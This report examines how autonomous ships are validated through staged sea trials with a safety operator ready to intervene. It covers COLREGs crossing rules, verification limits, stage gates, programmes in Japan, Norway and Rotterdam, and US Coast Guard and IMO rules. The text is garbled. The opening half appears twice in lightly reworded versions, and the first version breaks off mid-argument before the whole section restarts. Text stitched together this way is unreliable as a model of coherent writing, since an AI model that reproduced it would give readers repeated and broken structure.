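# Validating autonomous vessels by staged sea trials with a human ready to intervene, and why the method does not scale

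## What autonomous vessels do and what a sea trial is meant to prove

An autonomous vessel has software that can choose its course and speed without a person steering, whether or not people are aboard. Developers usually test one in staged trials, which are real-world tests where the vessel must pass each stage before entering more difficult waters. A programme might begin in an empty bay in daylight and end among ferries and fishing boats at night. Throughout the trials, a safety operator watches from on board, an escort boat or the shore, and is responsible for taking control before harm occurs.

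The vessels in or near such trials in 2026 share little beyond the software. The smallest are survey and naval craft. Subsea Fenix received a hybrid uncrewed survey vessel in September, according to Maritime Journal's *Autonomous Vessels & Technology* news page. The American shipbuilder HII put two Romulus-25 boats, built for the US Marine Corps, through seakeeping runs, government-led assessments of the autonomy and tests in degraded environments (MarineLink, *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test*, 2026). The US Navy's medium-sized uncrewed vessels are larger, and one deployed for the first time in October (Seck, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, 2026).

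In September 2022 the small electric ferry milliAmpere 2 carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, making 400 crossings in three weeks (Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*). In Japan a much larger ferry, the 942-gross-ton Olympia Dream Seto, passed inspection as an autonomous vessel in December 2025. Two container ships and a roll-on roll-off cargo ship had followed by the end of March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026), which runs the project behind them. On inland waters the 135-metre container vessel Letitia undocked, sailed through the port of Rotterdam among ordinary traffic and docked again (The Maritime Executive, *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*). The largest project, still only a study, would leave the bridge of a 325,000-ton ore carrier empty during quiet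 ocean passages (The Maritime Executive, *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*).

### One crossing encounter

Suppose an autonomous vessel is heading north at 10 knots. A cargo ship lies two nautical miles ahead and two to the east, heading west, also at 10 knots. If neither changes course or speed, they collide in 12 minutes.

The vessel first detects the cargo ship with its sensors. Radar gives the ship's distance and bearing, cameras may show what kind of ship it is, and a receiver collects the position, course and speed that the ship broadcasts over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Tracking software then merges these data into a single track, an estimate of where the ship is and where it is going. Every later step relies on this estimate, along with any error in it.

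The software uses the track to calculate the closest point of approach, where the two vessels will be nearest each other. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the time to the closest point is t = −(r · v) / |v|², and the distance at that time is |r + vt|. Here t is 12 minutes and the distance is zero, so the collision avoidance system (the software that detects a risk of collision and chooses a manoeuvre) has to determine which vessel should give way.

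The answer lies in the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, set out the rules that matter most to such software:

- Rule 13 covers overtaking, which means approaching another vessel from more than 22.5 degrees behind her beam (the line straight out from her side). The overtaking vessel keeps clear.
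- Rule 14 covers two power-driven vessels meeting head-on. Both turn to starboard and pass port to port.
- Rule 15 covers crossing. The vessel that has the other on her own starboard side gives way, preferably by passing behind.
- Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to act early and substantially.
- Rule 17 requires the other vessel, the stand-on vessel, to hold course and speed. She may act once it is apparent that the give-way vessel is not doing so, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.
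- Rule 8 governs the manner of any avoiding action: in good time, and large enough for the other ship to notice.

The cargo ship is to starboard, so the autonomous vessel must give way under Rule 15. Eriksen and colleagues divide the choice of manoeuvre among three layers of software. A high-level planner draws an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles. A middle layer adjusts that route to avoid moving vessels in line with the rules, and in this encounter it would order a clear turn to starboard. A short-term layer handles emergencies, including the Rule 17 case in which the other ship should give way but does not. A controller then converts the chosen course and speed into rudder and engine commands. The vessel responds at a rate that depends on its mass, the wind and the current, and the cycle repeats with new detections.

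By contrast, the planner that Vatle and colleagues tested for milliAmpere 2 keeps the ferry on a fixed path and changes only its speed, which suits a narrow canal. They acknowledge that it does not fully align with the COLREGs, because the rules rely more on changes of course.

### Why the rules supply no pass mark

Miss distance alone does not show whether the vessel in the example passed. If we assume for simplicity that it turns instantly, an immediate turn of 40 degrees to starboard takes it behind the cargo ship with 0.97 nautical miles to spare. The same turn made four minutes before the collision would leave 0.32 nautical miles, and an immediate turn of only 10 degrees would leave 0.25. All three turns avoid a collision, and the last two miss by similar distances. But the second turn is late and large, while the third is early and so slight that the cargo ship's officer might not notice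 it.

Rule 8, as Portreath Harbour reproduces it, requires action "in ample time" and alterations "large enough to be readily apparent", both only if the circumstances admit. It doesn't specify minutes or degrees, and Rule 6 requires a "safe speed" without giving a figure in knots. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) points out that the drafters deliberately left the rules flexible to fit a wide range of situations. An experienced captain applies them by judging visibility, sea room and the size of the ships, but a tester has to choose specific numbers, and the verdict depends partly on that choice.

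The boundaries between rules also vary. Eriksen and colleagues report that court decisions treat courses within about 6 degrees of directly opposite as head-on. In *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* (2023), Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues use an adjustable default of 5 degrees in their test tool. An encounter at 5.5 degrees would therefore fall under Rule 14 by the first limit and possibly under Rule 15 by the second. Pedersen and colleagues add that the rules describe encounters between two ships and give no explicit requirements for several at once. A vessel may have to turn for a ship on one side while Rule 17 requires it to hold its course for a ship on the other. Researchers have tried to convert the wording into formal logic or penalty scores, but Vasanthan and colleagues say this remains difficult.

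### What a trial has to show

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its written requirements, from validation, which shows that the system is safe enough for its real use. For example, a planner like milliAmpere 2's could fully satisfy a specification that requires only collision-free speed changes along a fixed path. Nobody would yet know whether nearby skippers can understand what the ferry is doing when it slows down and they expect it to turn.

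In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) draw a stricter distinction between verification and testing. Verification means proving that a safety property holds for every possible setting of the system and every possible input, while testing means checking the property for a finite selection of settings and inputs. By that standard every sea trial, however long, is testing, and some further argument has to cover the untested settings and inputs.

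The usual benchmark for whether a vessel is safe enough is the equivalence principle, which requires a new design to be at least as safe as a conventional one. But Vasanthan and colleagues note that human behaviour is hard to measure, so the baseline is uncertain.

A trial result also holds only for the operating conditions, meaning the waters, traffic, weather and light for which the developer declares the system fit. Exposure is the amount of observation within those conditions, measured in hours, miles or encounters. The choice of unit matters because a total of four hundred canal crossings, for example, does not show how many involved another boat on a collision course. An intervention is any moment when a safety operator overrides or stops the autonomous system, and a count of interventions is meaningful only alongside the exposure over which they occurred.

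Testers most want to find edge cases, which are rare situations, or combinations of ordinary ones, that the system handles wrongly or that its designers did not provide for. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which the camera image is somewhat degraded and the other vessel is at an unusual angle or behind a wave. The image classifier might handle degraded images in general but fail on that combination.

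In practice, a successful trial leads to permission to reduce human involvement. Japan's inspection scheme does this in two stages, as described by the shipping company NYK (2026). A vessel first receives a certificate that requires people to take part in every task of the autonomous navigation system. After a second inspection, it may sail with its ordinary crew and without the developers. Olympia Dream Seto took five months to move from the first stage to the second. In Norway, one shipowner reported that the maritime authority had let it cut a crew from five to three after successful tests with no safety incidents, according to *Coast Guard*, Von Ah's (2025) testimony to the US Congress.

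### Where the safety operator sits

A safety operator on board has the best view of the situation and can take the controls directly. Larger vessels normally have a crew anyway, so this is the natural arrangement for a cargo ship or an inland barge. With the assistance products developed from the Rotterdam demonstration, the skipper stays responsible and can intervene at any moment.

Small survey and naval craft may have no room for anyone aboard, so the safety operator can follow closely in an escort boat, holding a remote control or a stop switch. The operator can judge distances by eye, but from a different position than the vessel's, and depends on a short radio link. The escort also adds to the traffic, and other skippers may give way to it or keep clear of the pair when they would have responded differently to a lone drone boat.

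A safety operator ashore works through cameras, instruments and a communications link. Von Ah reports that Canada requires small uncrewed vessels to have a qualified person at a remote-control centre at all times, either operating the vessel or standing by to take over. The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026) shows the mobile centre, parked at the port, that supported Olympia Dream Seto during its December 2025 demonstration. Working from shore also makes it possible for one person to oversee several vessels. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes vessels that navigate themselves and notify people ashore when they need support.

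The communication link between the remote operator and the vessel is the weak point. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* describes a hypothetical accident in which a remote operator recognises that a collision is coming, but the connection drops before the operator can send a command. The important measure is the takeover time, which runs from the first sign that a person is needed until that person takes effective control action. In this accident, the operator never gets to take that action.

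### The claim, and who holds it

This report examines the claim that staged trials with a human ready to intervene work for a few simple vessels, but require more testing than any budget can cover as vessels become more complex, more of them enter service, and more edge cases become known.

Much of the published argument that sea trials alone are not enough comes from DNV, the Norwegian classification society (a body that certifies ships), and its research partners. Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues wrote in *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (2020) that safe deployment "will not be feasible based on real-life testing only". Pedersen and colleagues explained why in a 2023 paper. Traffic situations follow a long-tailed distribution, in which the common ones occur within the first months or years of operation and others perhaps once in 10, 100 or 1,000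 years. Sea trials and supervised pilot operation expose the failures that common situations trigger, but many others may remain because the trials have covered "merely a fraction of the operation space".

They make another observation that seems to me more damaging to staging in particular.

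## What autonomous vessels do and what a sea trial is meant to prove

An autonomous vessel has software that can choose its course and speed without a person steering, whether or not people are aboard. Developers usually test one in staged sea trials, in which the vessel must pass each stage before moving to more difficult waters. A programme might begin in an empty bay in daylight and end among ferries and fishing boats at night. Throughout the trials, the vessel is watched by a safety operator, a person on board, on an escort boat or ashore whose task is to take control before harm occurs.

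The vessels in or near such trials in 2026 have little in common beyond the software. The smallest are survey and naval craft. Subsea Fenix took delivery of a hybrid uncrewed survey vessel in September, according to Maritime Journal's *Autonomous Vessels & Technology* news page. The American shipbuilder HII put two Romulus-25 boats, built for the US Marine Corps, through seakeeping runs, government-led assessments of their autonomy and tests in degraded environments, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026). In October, Seck's *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (2026) reported the first deployment of one of the US Navy's medium-sized uncrewed vessels.

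Ferries came earlier, including the small electric milliAmpere 2 in Trondheim, Norway. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel's *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* reports that it carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in September 2022, making 400 crossings in three weeks. In Japan, the larger Olympia Dream Seto, at 942 gross tons, passed inspection as an autonomous vessel in December 2025. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which runs the project behind the ship, reports that two container ships and a roll-on roll-off cargo ship had followed by the end of March 2026. On inland waters, The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* describes how the 135-metre container vessel Letitia undocked, sailed through the port of Rotterdam among ordinary traffic and docked again. For the largest ocean-going ships, autonomy is still being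 studied. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* covers a study of leaving the bridge of a 325,000-deadweight-ton ore carrier empty during quiet ocean passages.

### One crossing encounter

Suppose an autonomous vessel is heading north at 10 knots. A cargo ship is two nautical miles ahead and two to the east, heading west, also at 10 knots. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 12 minutes.

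The vessel first detects the cargo ship with its sensors. Radar gives the ship's distance and bearing, cameras may show what kind of ship it is, and a receiver collects the position, course and speed that the ship broadcasts over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Tracking software then merges this information into a single track, an estimate of where the ship is and where it is going. Every later step relies on that estimate, along with any error in it.

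The software uses the track to calculate the closest point of approach, when the two vessels will be nearest each other. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the time to the closest point is t = −(r · v) / |v|², and the distance at that moment is the length of r + vt. Here t is 12 minutes and the distance is zero, so the collision avoidance system (the software that detects a risk of collision and chooses a manoeuvre) has to determine which vessel must give way.

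The answer lies in the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, set out the rules that matter most to such software:

- Rule 13 covers overtaking, which means approaching another vessel from more than 22.5 degrees behind her beam (the line straight out from her side). The overtaking vessel keeps clear.
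- Rule 14 covers two power-driven vessels meeting head-on. Both turn to starboard and pass port to port.
- Rule 15 covers crossing. The vessel that has the other on her own starboard side gives way, preferably by passing behind.
- Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to act early and substantially.
- Rule 17 requires the other vessel, the stand-on vessel, to hold course and speed. She may act once it is apparent that the give-way vessel is not doing so, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.
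- Rule 8 governs the manner of any avoiding action: in good time, and large enough for the other ship to notice.

The cargo ship is to starboard, so Rule 15 makes the autonomous vessel give way. Eriksen and colleagues divide the choice of manoeuvre among three layers of software. A high-level planner draws an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles. A middle layer adjusts that route to avoid moving vessels as the rules require, and in this encounter it would order a clear turn to starboard. A short-term layer handles emergencies, including the case in Rule 17 where the other ship should give way but does not. A controller then converts the chosen course and speed into rudder and engine commands. The vessel responds as fast as its mass, the wind and the current allow, and the cycle repeats with new detections.

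The planner that Vatle and colleagues tested for milliAmpere 2 keeps the ferry on a fixed path and changes only its speed, which suits a narrow canal. They acknowledge that the planner does not fully align with the COLREGs, because the rules rely more on changes of course.

### Why the rules supply no pass mark

Miss distance alone is not enough to judge whether the vessel in the example passed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vessel changes heading instantly. A 40-degree turn to starboard made at once takes it behind the cargo ship with 0.97 nautical miles to spare. The same turn made four minutes before the collision would occur leaves 0.32 nautical miles, and a turn of only 10 degrees made at once leaves 0.25. All three turns avoid a collision, and a tester who looked only at miss distance would rate the last two about equal. But the cargo ship's officer would wait anxiously for the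 late 40-degree turn and might not notice the early 10-degree turn.

Rule 8, as reproduced by Portreath Harbour, requires action "in ample time" and alterations "large enough to be readily apparent", in both cases only if the circumstances admit. It doesn't specify minutes or degrees, and Rule 6 requires a "safe speed" without giving a figure in knots. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, point out that the rules are intentionally flexible so that they fit a wide range of situations. An experienced captain applies them by judging visibility, sea room and the size of the ships, but a tester has to choose a number, and the test result depends partly on that choice.

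The boundaries between rules are not fixed either. Eriksen and colleagues report that court decisions treat courses within about 6 degrees of exactly opposite as head-on. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023) use 5 degrees in the test tool they describe in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, and let the user change it. They add that the rules describe encounters between two ships and give no explicit requirements for several at once. A vessel may have to turn for a ship on one side while Rule 17 requires it to hold its course for a ship on the other. Researchers have tried to convert the rules into formal logic or penalty scores, but Vasanthan and colleagues consider this still difficult.

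### What a trial has to show

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its written requirements, from validation, which shows that the system is safe enough for its real use. A planner like milliAmpere 2's could satisfy a specification that requires only collision-free speed changes along a fixed path, but that would not show whether nearby skippers can understand what the ferry is doing when it slows down and they expect it to turn.

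*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) defines verification more strictly, as proving that a safety property holds for every possible setting of the system and every possible input. Testing means checking the property for a finite selection of settings and inputs. By these definitions every sea trial, however long, is testing, and a further argument has to cover the settings and inputs that were not tried.

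The usual benchmark for "safe enough" is the equivalence principle, which requires a new design to be at least as safe as a conventional one. But Vasanthan and colleagues note that human behaviour is hard to measure, so the baseline for comparison is uncertain.

A trial result also holds only for the operating conditions, meaning the waters, traffic, weather and light for which the developer declares the system fit. Exposure is the amount of observation within those conditions, measured in hours, miles or encounters. The choice of unit matters because a total of four hundred canal crossings, for example, does not show how many involved another boat on a collision course. An intervention is any moment at which a safety operator overrides or stops the autonomous system. A count of interventions means little without the exposure over which they occurred.

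Testers most want to find edge cases, which are rare situations, or combinations of ordinary ones, that the system handles wrongly or that its designers did not provide for. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which the camera image is degraded and the other vessel is also at an unusual angle or behind a wave. The image classifier might handle degraded images in general but still fail on that combination.

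In practice, a successful trial earns a vessel permission to operate with less human involvement. Under Japan's inspection scheme, as the shipping company NYK (2026) describes it, a vessel first receives a certificate that requires people to take part in every task of the autonomous navigation system. After a second inspection, it may sail with its crew but without the developers. Olympia Dream Seto moved from the first stage to the second in five months. In *Coast Guard*, Von Ah (2025) told the US Congress that a shipowner in Norway said the maritime authority had let it cut a crew from five to three after successful tests with no safety incidents.

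### Where the safety operator sits

A safety operator on board has the most direct view and can take the controls by hand. Larger vessels normally have a crew already, so this is the natural arrangement for a cargo ship or an inland barge. The Maritime Executive reports that in the assistance products that grew out of the Rotterdam demonstration, the skipper stays responsible and can intervene at any moment.

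Small survey and naval craft may have no room for a safety operator, who can instead follow close behind in an escort boat with a remote control or a stop switch. The operator can judge distances by eye, but from a different position than the vessel's, and depends on a short radio link. The escort also adds to the traffic, and other skippers may keep clear of the pair when they would have responded differently to a drone boat alone.

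A safety operator ashore works through cameras, instruments and a communications link. Canada requires small uncrewed vessels to have a qualified person at a remote-control centre at all times, either operating the vessel or standing by to take over, according to Von Ah. A mobile centre at the port supported the December 2025 demonstration of the Olympia Dream Seto, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026). One person ashore could also oversee several vessels. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes vessels that navigate themselves and, when they need support, notify people ashore.

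The weak point of remote intervention is the communication link. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* describes a hypothetical accident in which a remote operator recognises that a collision is coming, but the connection drops and the operator never takes effective control. The measure that matters is takeover time, which runs from the first sign that the vessel needs a person to that person's effective control action.

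### The claim, and who holds it

This report examines the claim that staged trials with a human ready to intervene work for a few simple vessels, but that the testing required eventually exceeds any test budget as vessels become more complex, more of them enter use, and more edge cases become known.

Much of the published case that sea trials are not enough on their own comes from DNV, the Norwegian classification society (a body that certifies ships), and its research partners. Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues wrote in *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (2020) that safe deployment "will not be feasible based on real-life testing only". Pedersen and colleagues explained why in a 2023 paper. Traffic situations follow a long-tailed distribution, in which the common ones turn up in the first months or years of operation and others perhaps once in 10, 100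 or 1,000 years. Sea trials and supervised pilot operation expose the failures that common situations trigger, but many others may remain because the trials have covered "merely a fraction of the operation space".

According to the same paper, situations that people find difficult may be easy for the software, and vice versa. But staged trials rank waters by how difficult people find them. If the order is different for the software, a vessel may manage a crowded harbour and fail in a quiet bay, so the early stages protect less than they appear to.

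Sitorus and colleagues argue that subsystems that each work correctly can still cause failures when they interact, so testing components separately gives limited evidence about the whole. Vasanthan and colleagues add that the effect of software updates on overall behaviour is hard to predict. Rare situations also occur more often as more autonomous vessels enter service. If one vessel meets a situation once in 100 years, a fleet of 100 similar vessels meets it about once a year.

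DNV has an interest in this conclusion because it develops simulation tools for testing, as its *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* shows. Published simulation testing was also limited when *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 132 research papers. Eighty-six papers used simulations of between one and twelve scenarios, three used a real or model boat, and the rest included no tests.

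Support for introducing autonomous vessels step by step comes mainly from within the industry. Marine Technology News' *MASS Momentum* (2026), written after the adoption of the non-mandatory MASS Code for autonomous ships, calls for new capabilities "in controlled phases", beginning with decision support for the crew. It argues that testing at each step lets people learn from real operations and builds trust among crews and regulators. The autonomy developer Avikus expects real-world data to inform the later mandatory code, according to The Maritime Executive. *Prototype Warfare* (2026), an opinion piece in the same publication, urges the US Navy to make experiments at sea routine. Regulators have a practical reason to agree. US Coast Guard officials told Von Ah's office that they had not yet evaluated enough examples of the technology to fit it into existing rules, and more trials would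 supply those examples.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Marine Technology News concedes that traditional testing alone cannot capture the full range of scenarios, and Pedersen and colleagues say real trials are still needed to confirm simulated results. The trade press defends a way to bring a technology into service, while the DNV researchers doubt that sea trials can prove how few failures remain. Someone planning a programme can accept both positions. The open questions are how much risk passing a stage removes and how much of the rest a safety operator can catch.

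## Setting the stages and deciding when to move on

Between stages there is a gate, a condition that the vessel must meet before the developer takes it into more difficult waters. For each stage, planners should write down in advance its purpose, what must already be true when it starts, what result counts as a pass, and who can authorise it. Developers usually start on the test bench, then move to a model basin, sheltered water, a harbour, the coast and the open sea, and take people off the vessel last. None of the rules discussed below prescribes this order, and some programmes depart from it.

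### On the bench and in the basin

Engineers bench-test the software to find faults where a failure cannot cause a collision. The fullest form is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which they connect the vessel's actual control computer to a simulator. The simulator generates the signals that radar, cameras and AIS would supply, the computer responds with rudder and engine commands, and the simulator calculates where the vessel would go. The stage can start once the software runs in ordinary simulation. It ends when a single version of the software completes an agreed set of scenarios without a failure. The developer's management can authorise this stage because it puts nobody outside the company at risk.

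In *Navigating the Uncharted Waters*, Arnaoot (2025) proposes six phases with numerical criteria for moving on. In the first, the tester uses ships from a real port's AIS recordings as moving obstacles. The software plans a path through them, and a checking program flags any moment when the boat comes closer to another vessel than a set limit. To pass, the software must complete paths totalling at least 5,000 nautical miles with no failures. The second phase repeats the exercise with the hardware in the loop. After any change, the developer must rerun every case, because in Arnaoot's experience a fix for one case can break another.

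At 10 knots, 5,000 miles is 500 hours of sailing, and a later section works out what can be concluded from such a record. The recorded ships follow their original tracks whatever the test boat does. Even over more miles, a boat could therefore pass this gate without ever meeting a ship that reacts to it.

Engineers can also check on the bench whether the system is fast enough, because they can measure each of its delays ashore. Arnaoot gives the example of a boat travelling at 10 metres per second with a laser scanner that reaches 100 metres. If another boat approaches head-on at the same speed, they meet in 5 seconds, and a safety factor of two cuts the available time to 2.5 seconds. Two scans take 0.4 seconds, the steering and the engine need 0.5 seconds each, and the emergency stop takes 1 second. The total is 2.4 seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds to spare.

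A model basin adds real water. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has one that is 32 metres long and 6.4 metres wide, with a wave maker at one end. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (Gezer, Moreau and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of test stages that goes from simulation to this basin, then to the small harbour ferry milliAmpere1, and then to the crewed research ship Gunnerus. The same control code runs unchanged on a simulator or a model boat, so a team can enter the basin as soon as the code works in simulation. The team passes this stage if the model boat behaves as the simulation predicted, and the developer and the laboratory can judge that between themselves.

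Basin results carry over only partly to a full-size ship. Testers choose the model's speed so that its Froude number, U/√(gL), matches the ship's, where U is speed, L is length and g is gravitational acceleration. Waves and the vessel's motion in them then scale correctly. But friction and propeller performance depend on the Reynolds number, UL/ν, where ν is the water's kinematic viscosity. For a 1:32 model, one of the scales in NTNU's fleet, this number is about 180 times too low. Gezer and colleagues therefore expect the control design to carry over to a larger vessel but say that engineers must retune the controller's settings.

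They also compared simulated and measured wave forces on a moored model in 44 sea states. The simulation followed the measured trend but consistently overestimated the forces. They attribute this to differences between the simulated hull and the real model, including length, draught and mass.

A basin's size also limits the traffic it can represent. At 1:32 scale, the NTNU basin represents an area of water about 1,000 metres by 200. That is too small for the crossing encounter in the previous section, which began with the ships more than two nautical miles apart. A basin can show that a vessel in waves follows the course its software has chosen, but testing most decisions about giving way requires simulation or open water.

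### From sheltered water to the open sea

In sheltered water, such as an empty bay, the real sensors and hull work together for the first time. Before the trial starts, the safety operator needs a way to stop the vessel that does not depend on the autonomy software. The team should then practise stopping it, cut the radio link on purpose and set out targets, such as a buoy or a second boat. The vessel passes if it detects the targets, keeps its distance and stops on command every time. The maritime authority of the country where the trial takes place gives permission.

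A harbour adds docking and traffic that the team does not control. The vessel should enter with the software version that passed in sheltered water and with an agreed minimum passing distance. Sensible criteria for moving on are no collisions, no passes inside that distance, and a minimum number of head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. Without the last criterion, an hour in an empty harbour would count as much as an hour in a busy one. The port authority also takes part in the decision at this stage, since it has to warn other users.

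Coastal passages are long enough for the weather to change and the link to shore to fail unexpectedly. Before starting them, the team should therefore have tested the vessel's fallback state, a predefined condition, such as holding position, that it enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. To pass the coastal stage, the vessel must complete whole voyages from port to port in the conditions declared for it. The open-sea stage then tests its endurance, its performance in high waves, and whether its equipment can run for days without a technician. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, authorises a seagoing cargo ship's trials, but a coastal state still controls what happens in its own waters.

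Reducing the number of people aboard changes the safety system, so it needs its own trial. The team can first keep the crew on board as observers while operators ashore do the work. The trial passes if the observers never have to step in, even during staged equipment failures. The flag state decides whether the crew can be reduced, because it sets the minimum crew.

Arnaoot's ladder climbs by size of vessel as well as by waters:

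| Phase | Test | People | Condition for passing | Authorised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated port traffic, 5,000 nautical miles | Check some paths by hand | No failures | State's marine authority |
| 2 | The same with hardware in the loop | Check some paths by hand | No failures | Developer's management |
| 3 | Rubber boat around a port, about 15,000 miles | Monitor remotely | Repeats phase 2's condition | State's marine authority |
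| 4 | Craft up to 15 m, 15,000 miles and 150 port entries and departures | Crew aboard | No collisions; navigation errors ≤ 0.1%; system failures ≤ 1%; critical systems available 99.9% of the time | State's marine authority |
| 5 | Ship of 15–100 m, at least 150 port operations | Crew aboard | No collisions; ≤ 0.01%; ≤ 0.1%; 99.99% | State's marine authority |
| 6 | International voyages, 50,000 miles | Minimal crew | No collisions; ≤ 0.001%; ≤ 0.05%; 99.999% | IMO |

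The distances for phases 3, 4 and 6 add up to 80,000 nautical miles, or 333 days of continuous sailing at 10 knots. Any safety violation in the last phase means repeating the sea trials.

A planner could not use these gates as they stand. The third has no sea criterion, only the hardware-in-the-loop result from phase 2, which a boat could meet in the workshop. The error and failure rates are percentages, but the framework does not say whether they are percentages of voyages, hours or commands, which would give very different amounts. The availability figures are clearer, but the last is severe. Over 50,000 miles at 10 knots, 99.999% availability allows three minutes of downtime, so one slow restart of a critical computer would make the ship fail the gate.

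It is also wrong to name the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, as the final authority. The IMO writes the rules but leaves certification to flag states and the organisations they recognise.

### What actual programmes have done, and who is still aboard

Japan's MEGURI 2040 is the largest programme described here. Six vessels made demonstration voyages in its first stage, from January to March 2022. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025) reports that one went through congested Tokyo Bay and another covered about 750 kilometres in more than 18 hours. The voyages showed that berthing, operating in heavy traffic and supervising several vessels from shore needed more work, and the second stage concentrated on these three areas.

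The second stage has four vessels, and each passed its own inspection:

| Vessel | Length | Route | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto, ferry | 66 m | Okayama to Shodoshima, among islands and reefs | December 2025 |
| Genbu, container ship | 135 m | Kobe to Tokyo, with calls between | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2, roll-on roll-off ship | 174 m | Kushiro to Hitachi, with fog and fishing boats | March 2026 |
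| Mikage, container ship | 97 m | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

Two shore centres can support several autonomous vessels at once. One is permanent, and the other fits in a trailer that staff can tow to safety in a disaster.

The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) rates the vessels at Level 4, a term borrowed from cars for automation that needs no human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The vessels still carry crews, however. The foundation describes the benefit as a lighter workload, and the seafarers' union supports the project on that basis. The transport ministry is aiming for full commercial navigation by around 2030, and The Nippon Foundation (2026) wants half of Japan's coastal ships to be crewless by 2040. The foundation's announcements give routes, dates and certificates but no count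 of interventions, so an outsider cannot tell how often the crews had to take over.

Norway's programmes have moved in smaller steps. NTNU developed its docking and collision avoidance functions on milliAmpere1 before building milliAmpere2, the ferry that carried passengers in Trondheim. Gezer and colleagues describe the electric container ship Yara Birkeland as a full-scale test platform for uncrewed cargo operations. Von Ah's testimony gives the clearest example of a crew reduction, by a Norwegian owner that went from five people to three.

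In the 2026 Rotterdam trial, the inland container vessel Letitia, which can carry 610 standard containers, sailed from Amaliahaven, near the sea, to Waalhaven in the city. The Maritime Executive reports that she detected and avoided other vessels on the way, but not how many she met or whether anyone intervened. The trial led to assistance products, which is consistent with Marine Technology News's description of an industry moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operation.

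### What regulators ask for

The current U.S. guidance is the Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations*, issued on 1 June 2026. It replaced a policy letter on human-supervised testing and is not legally binding. The procedure depends on whether the vessel belongs to a class the Coast Guard inspects.

Before operating an uninspected survey drone, the developer should notify the Captain of the Port, the officer responsible for safety in that port area. The officer then reviews a concept of operations with twelve elements, including the location and schedule, the sensors, the procedure for intervention, what happens if communications fail, and how the vessel will comply with the COLREGs. The officer can restrict operations until the risks have been properly assessed.

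For an inspected vessel, the local inspection officer sends the proposal to headquarters, receives a recommendation and makes the final decision. The U.S. Coast Guard may then authorise a trial under human supervision. It encourages owners to record hours of use, alarms, maintenance and efficiencies gained. Developers should also record interventions and encounters, which are not on that list. The Coast Guard sets no numerical pass mark, but local officers may not approve a crew below the legal minimum, however well the trials have gone.

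The main international document is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). Governments can apply it voluntarily from 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships, but not warships or passenger ferries like Olympia Dream Seto. Approval has five steps, which may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation.

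A ship that is still being tested can operate under a provisional certificate. The developer can get one only after testing the individual systems and having the flag state accept any simulation results. The certificate limits the trial to a stated area and period. During the trial, the ship should have protection beyond what the final design provides, which could mean a crew that the finished ship would not carry. IMO's Code recommends model tests or simulation before the full-scale trial but states that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing".

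The standard for passing is equivalence with a conventional ship. The Code does not specify what this means in miles or failure rates, and the developer has to agree on the criteria with the flag state. Two flag states could therefore ask for very different amounts of evidence for the same ship.

IMO plans to narrow such differences during an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that the committee agreed to hold the phase, but that its working group ran out of time before discussing a framework. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea suggested three stages modelled on the phase for the ballast water convention.

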